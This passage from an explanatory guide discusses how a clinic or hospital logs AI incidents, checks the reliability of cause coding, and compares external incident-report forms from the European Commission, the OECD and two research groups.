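If every new model reopened every entry, staff would soon stop reading the notices. Engineers can run the safety questions automatically after each change and reopen only the entries whose controls depend on the changed part or whose rates have shifted. ASEMS cautions that recording how hazards, accidents and safety requirements relate to one another can also overload a poorly structured log and obscure the hazards. A clinic with one assistant can probably manage with the two tables above, but a hospital with forty AI tools needs a database.

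### How reliably people code causes

There is little evidence on how often organisations miscode the causes of AI incidents or later revise the codes. Mui and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on every classification in their small test. The three engineers who read AI agents' logs all agreed on only 16% of the steps that any of them marked. Picking out steps is a more detailed task than choosing a heading in a hazard log, so the clinic's rate of agreement probably falls somewhere in the wide range between those two results.

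Sidhu and colleagues find that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes at once, on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Nobody has applied any of the schemes to the whole database, so its entries can't yet give reliable counts of causes. The Goals, Methods, and Failures scheme marks each label as "known" or "potential", a two-level version of the clinic's grades.

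The clinic can check its own reliability with little effort by having a second reviewer recode a random sample of closed incidents without seeing the original codes. If 10 of 40 codes differ, the disagreement rate is about 25%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 41%. The two reviewers then discuss the ten cases, which usually shows whether somebody made a mistake or the headings overlap. The clinic should recode "user error" entries first, because choosing that heading spares both the clinic and the provider further work.

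### What incident forms ask about cause

An outside body may also want a report, and the form it uses affects how the clinic describes the cause. Sidhu and colleagues compare the existing forms and propose their own, and Mui and colleagues propose one for clinical reviews.

| Form | Question about cause | When reporters settle it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission's draft | "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?" | Definitive root causes wait for the final report |
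| OECD | Direct cause or contributing factor, with categories such as overreliance, intentional misuse and human error | The form has detailed categories from the start |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Describe the suspected factors, then tick any of eight, from data and model to governance, or "unknown" | Reporters can revise it in follow-up and final reports that share one identifier |
| Mui and colleagues | Trigger, mechanism, effect on care and corrective action | A review panel decides, and treats the classification as provisional |

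The Commission's short questions suit the first days after an incident, when nobody knows much. But the phrase "the likely cause" suggests a single answer, so a company that believes its user was to blame can name only the user. The form also asks for the software version, which might not include the revision of the system prompt. The clinic could answer the question about cause accurately by naming both the prompt and the model.

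Sidhu and colleagues' form is the better model for a hazard log. Reporters describe what the system visibly did in one field, with an instruction to avoid causal explanations, and enter suspected causes in another. Anyone who later doubts the cause can then recode the incident from a description that doesn't assume it. Reporters can mark a date or a number as known, estimated or unknown, but they can't do the same for a cause. Unless they explain in the free-text field how they know the cause, readers can't tell whether engineers established it by replay or the reporter guessed. The form also requires a model version without offering "unknown" as an answer, which may push some reporters to enter the version in use when they file the report. Adding a confidence grade beside each factor and an "unknown" box beside the version would fix both problems.

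Mui and colleagues want the reviewing body to be independent of the AI's developers and free of vendor ties. They allow AI tools to suggest codes for large numbers of cases but leave the final classification to people. They also warn that staff are less likely to report a near miss for this kind of review if they don't recognise that an AI system was involved. For example, a doctor who copies a wrong dose from an AI-written summary may report a prescribing error without mentioning the summary. The people who recode the AI incidents should therefore also read a sample of the incidents that staff filed as ordinary human mistakes.
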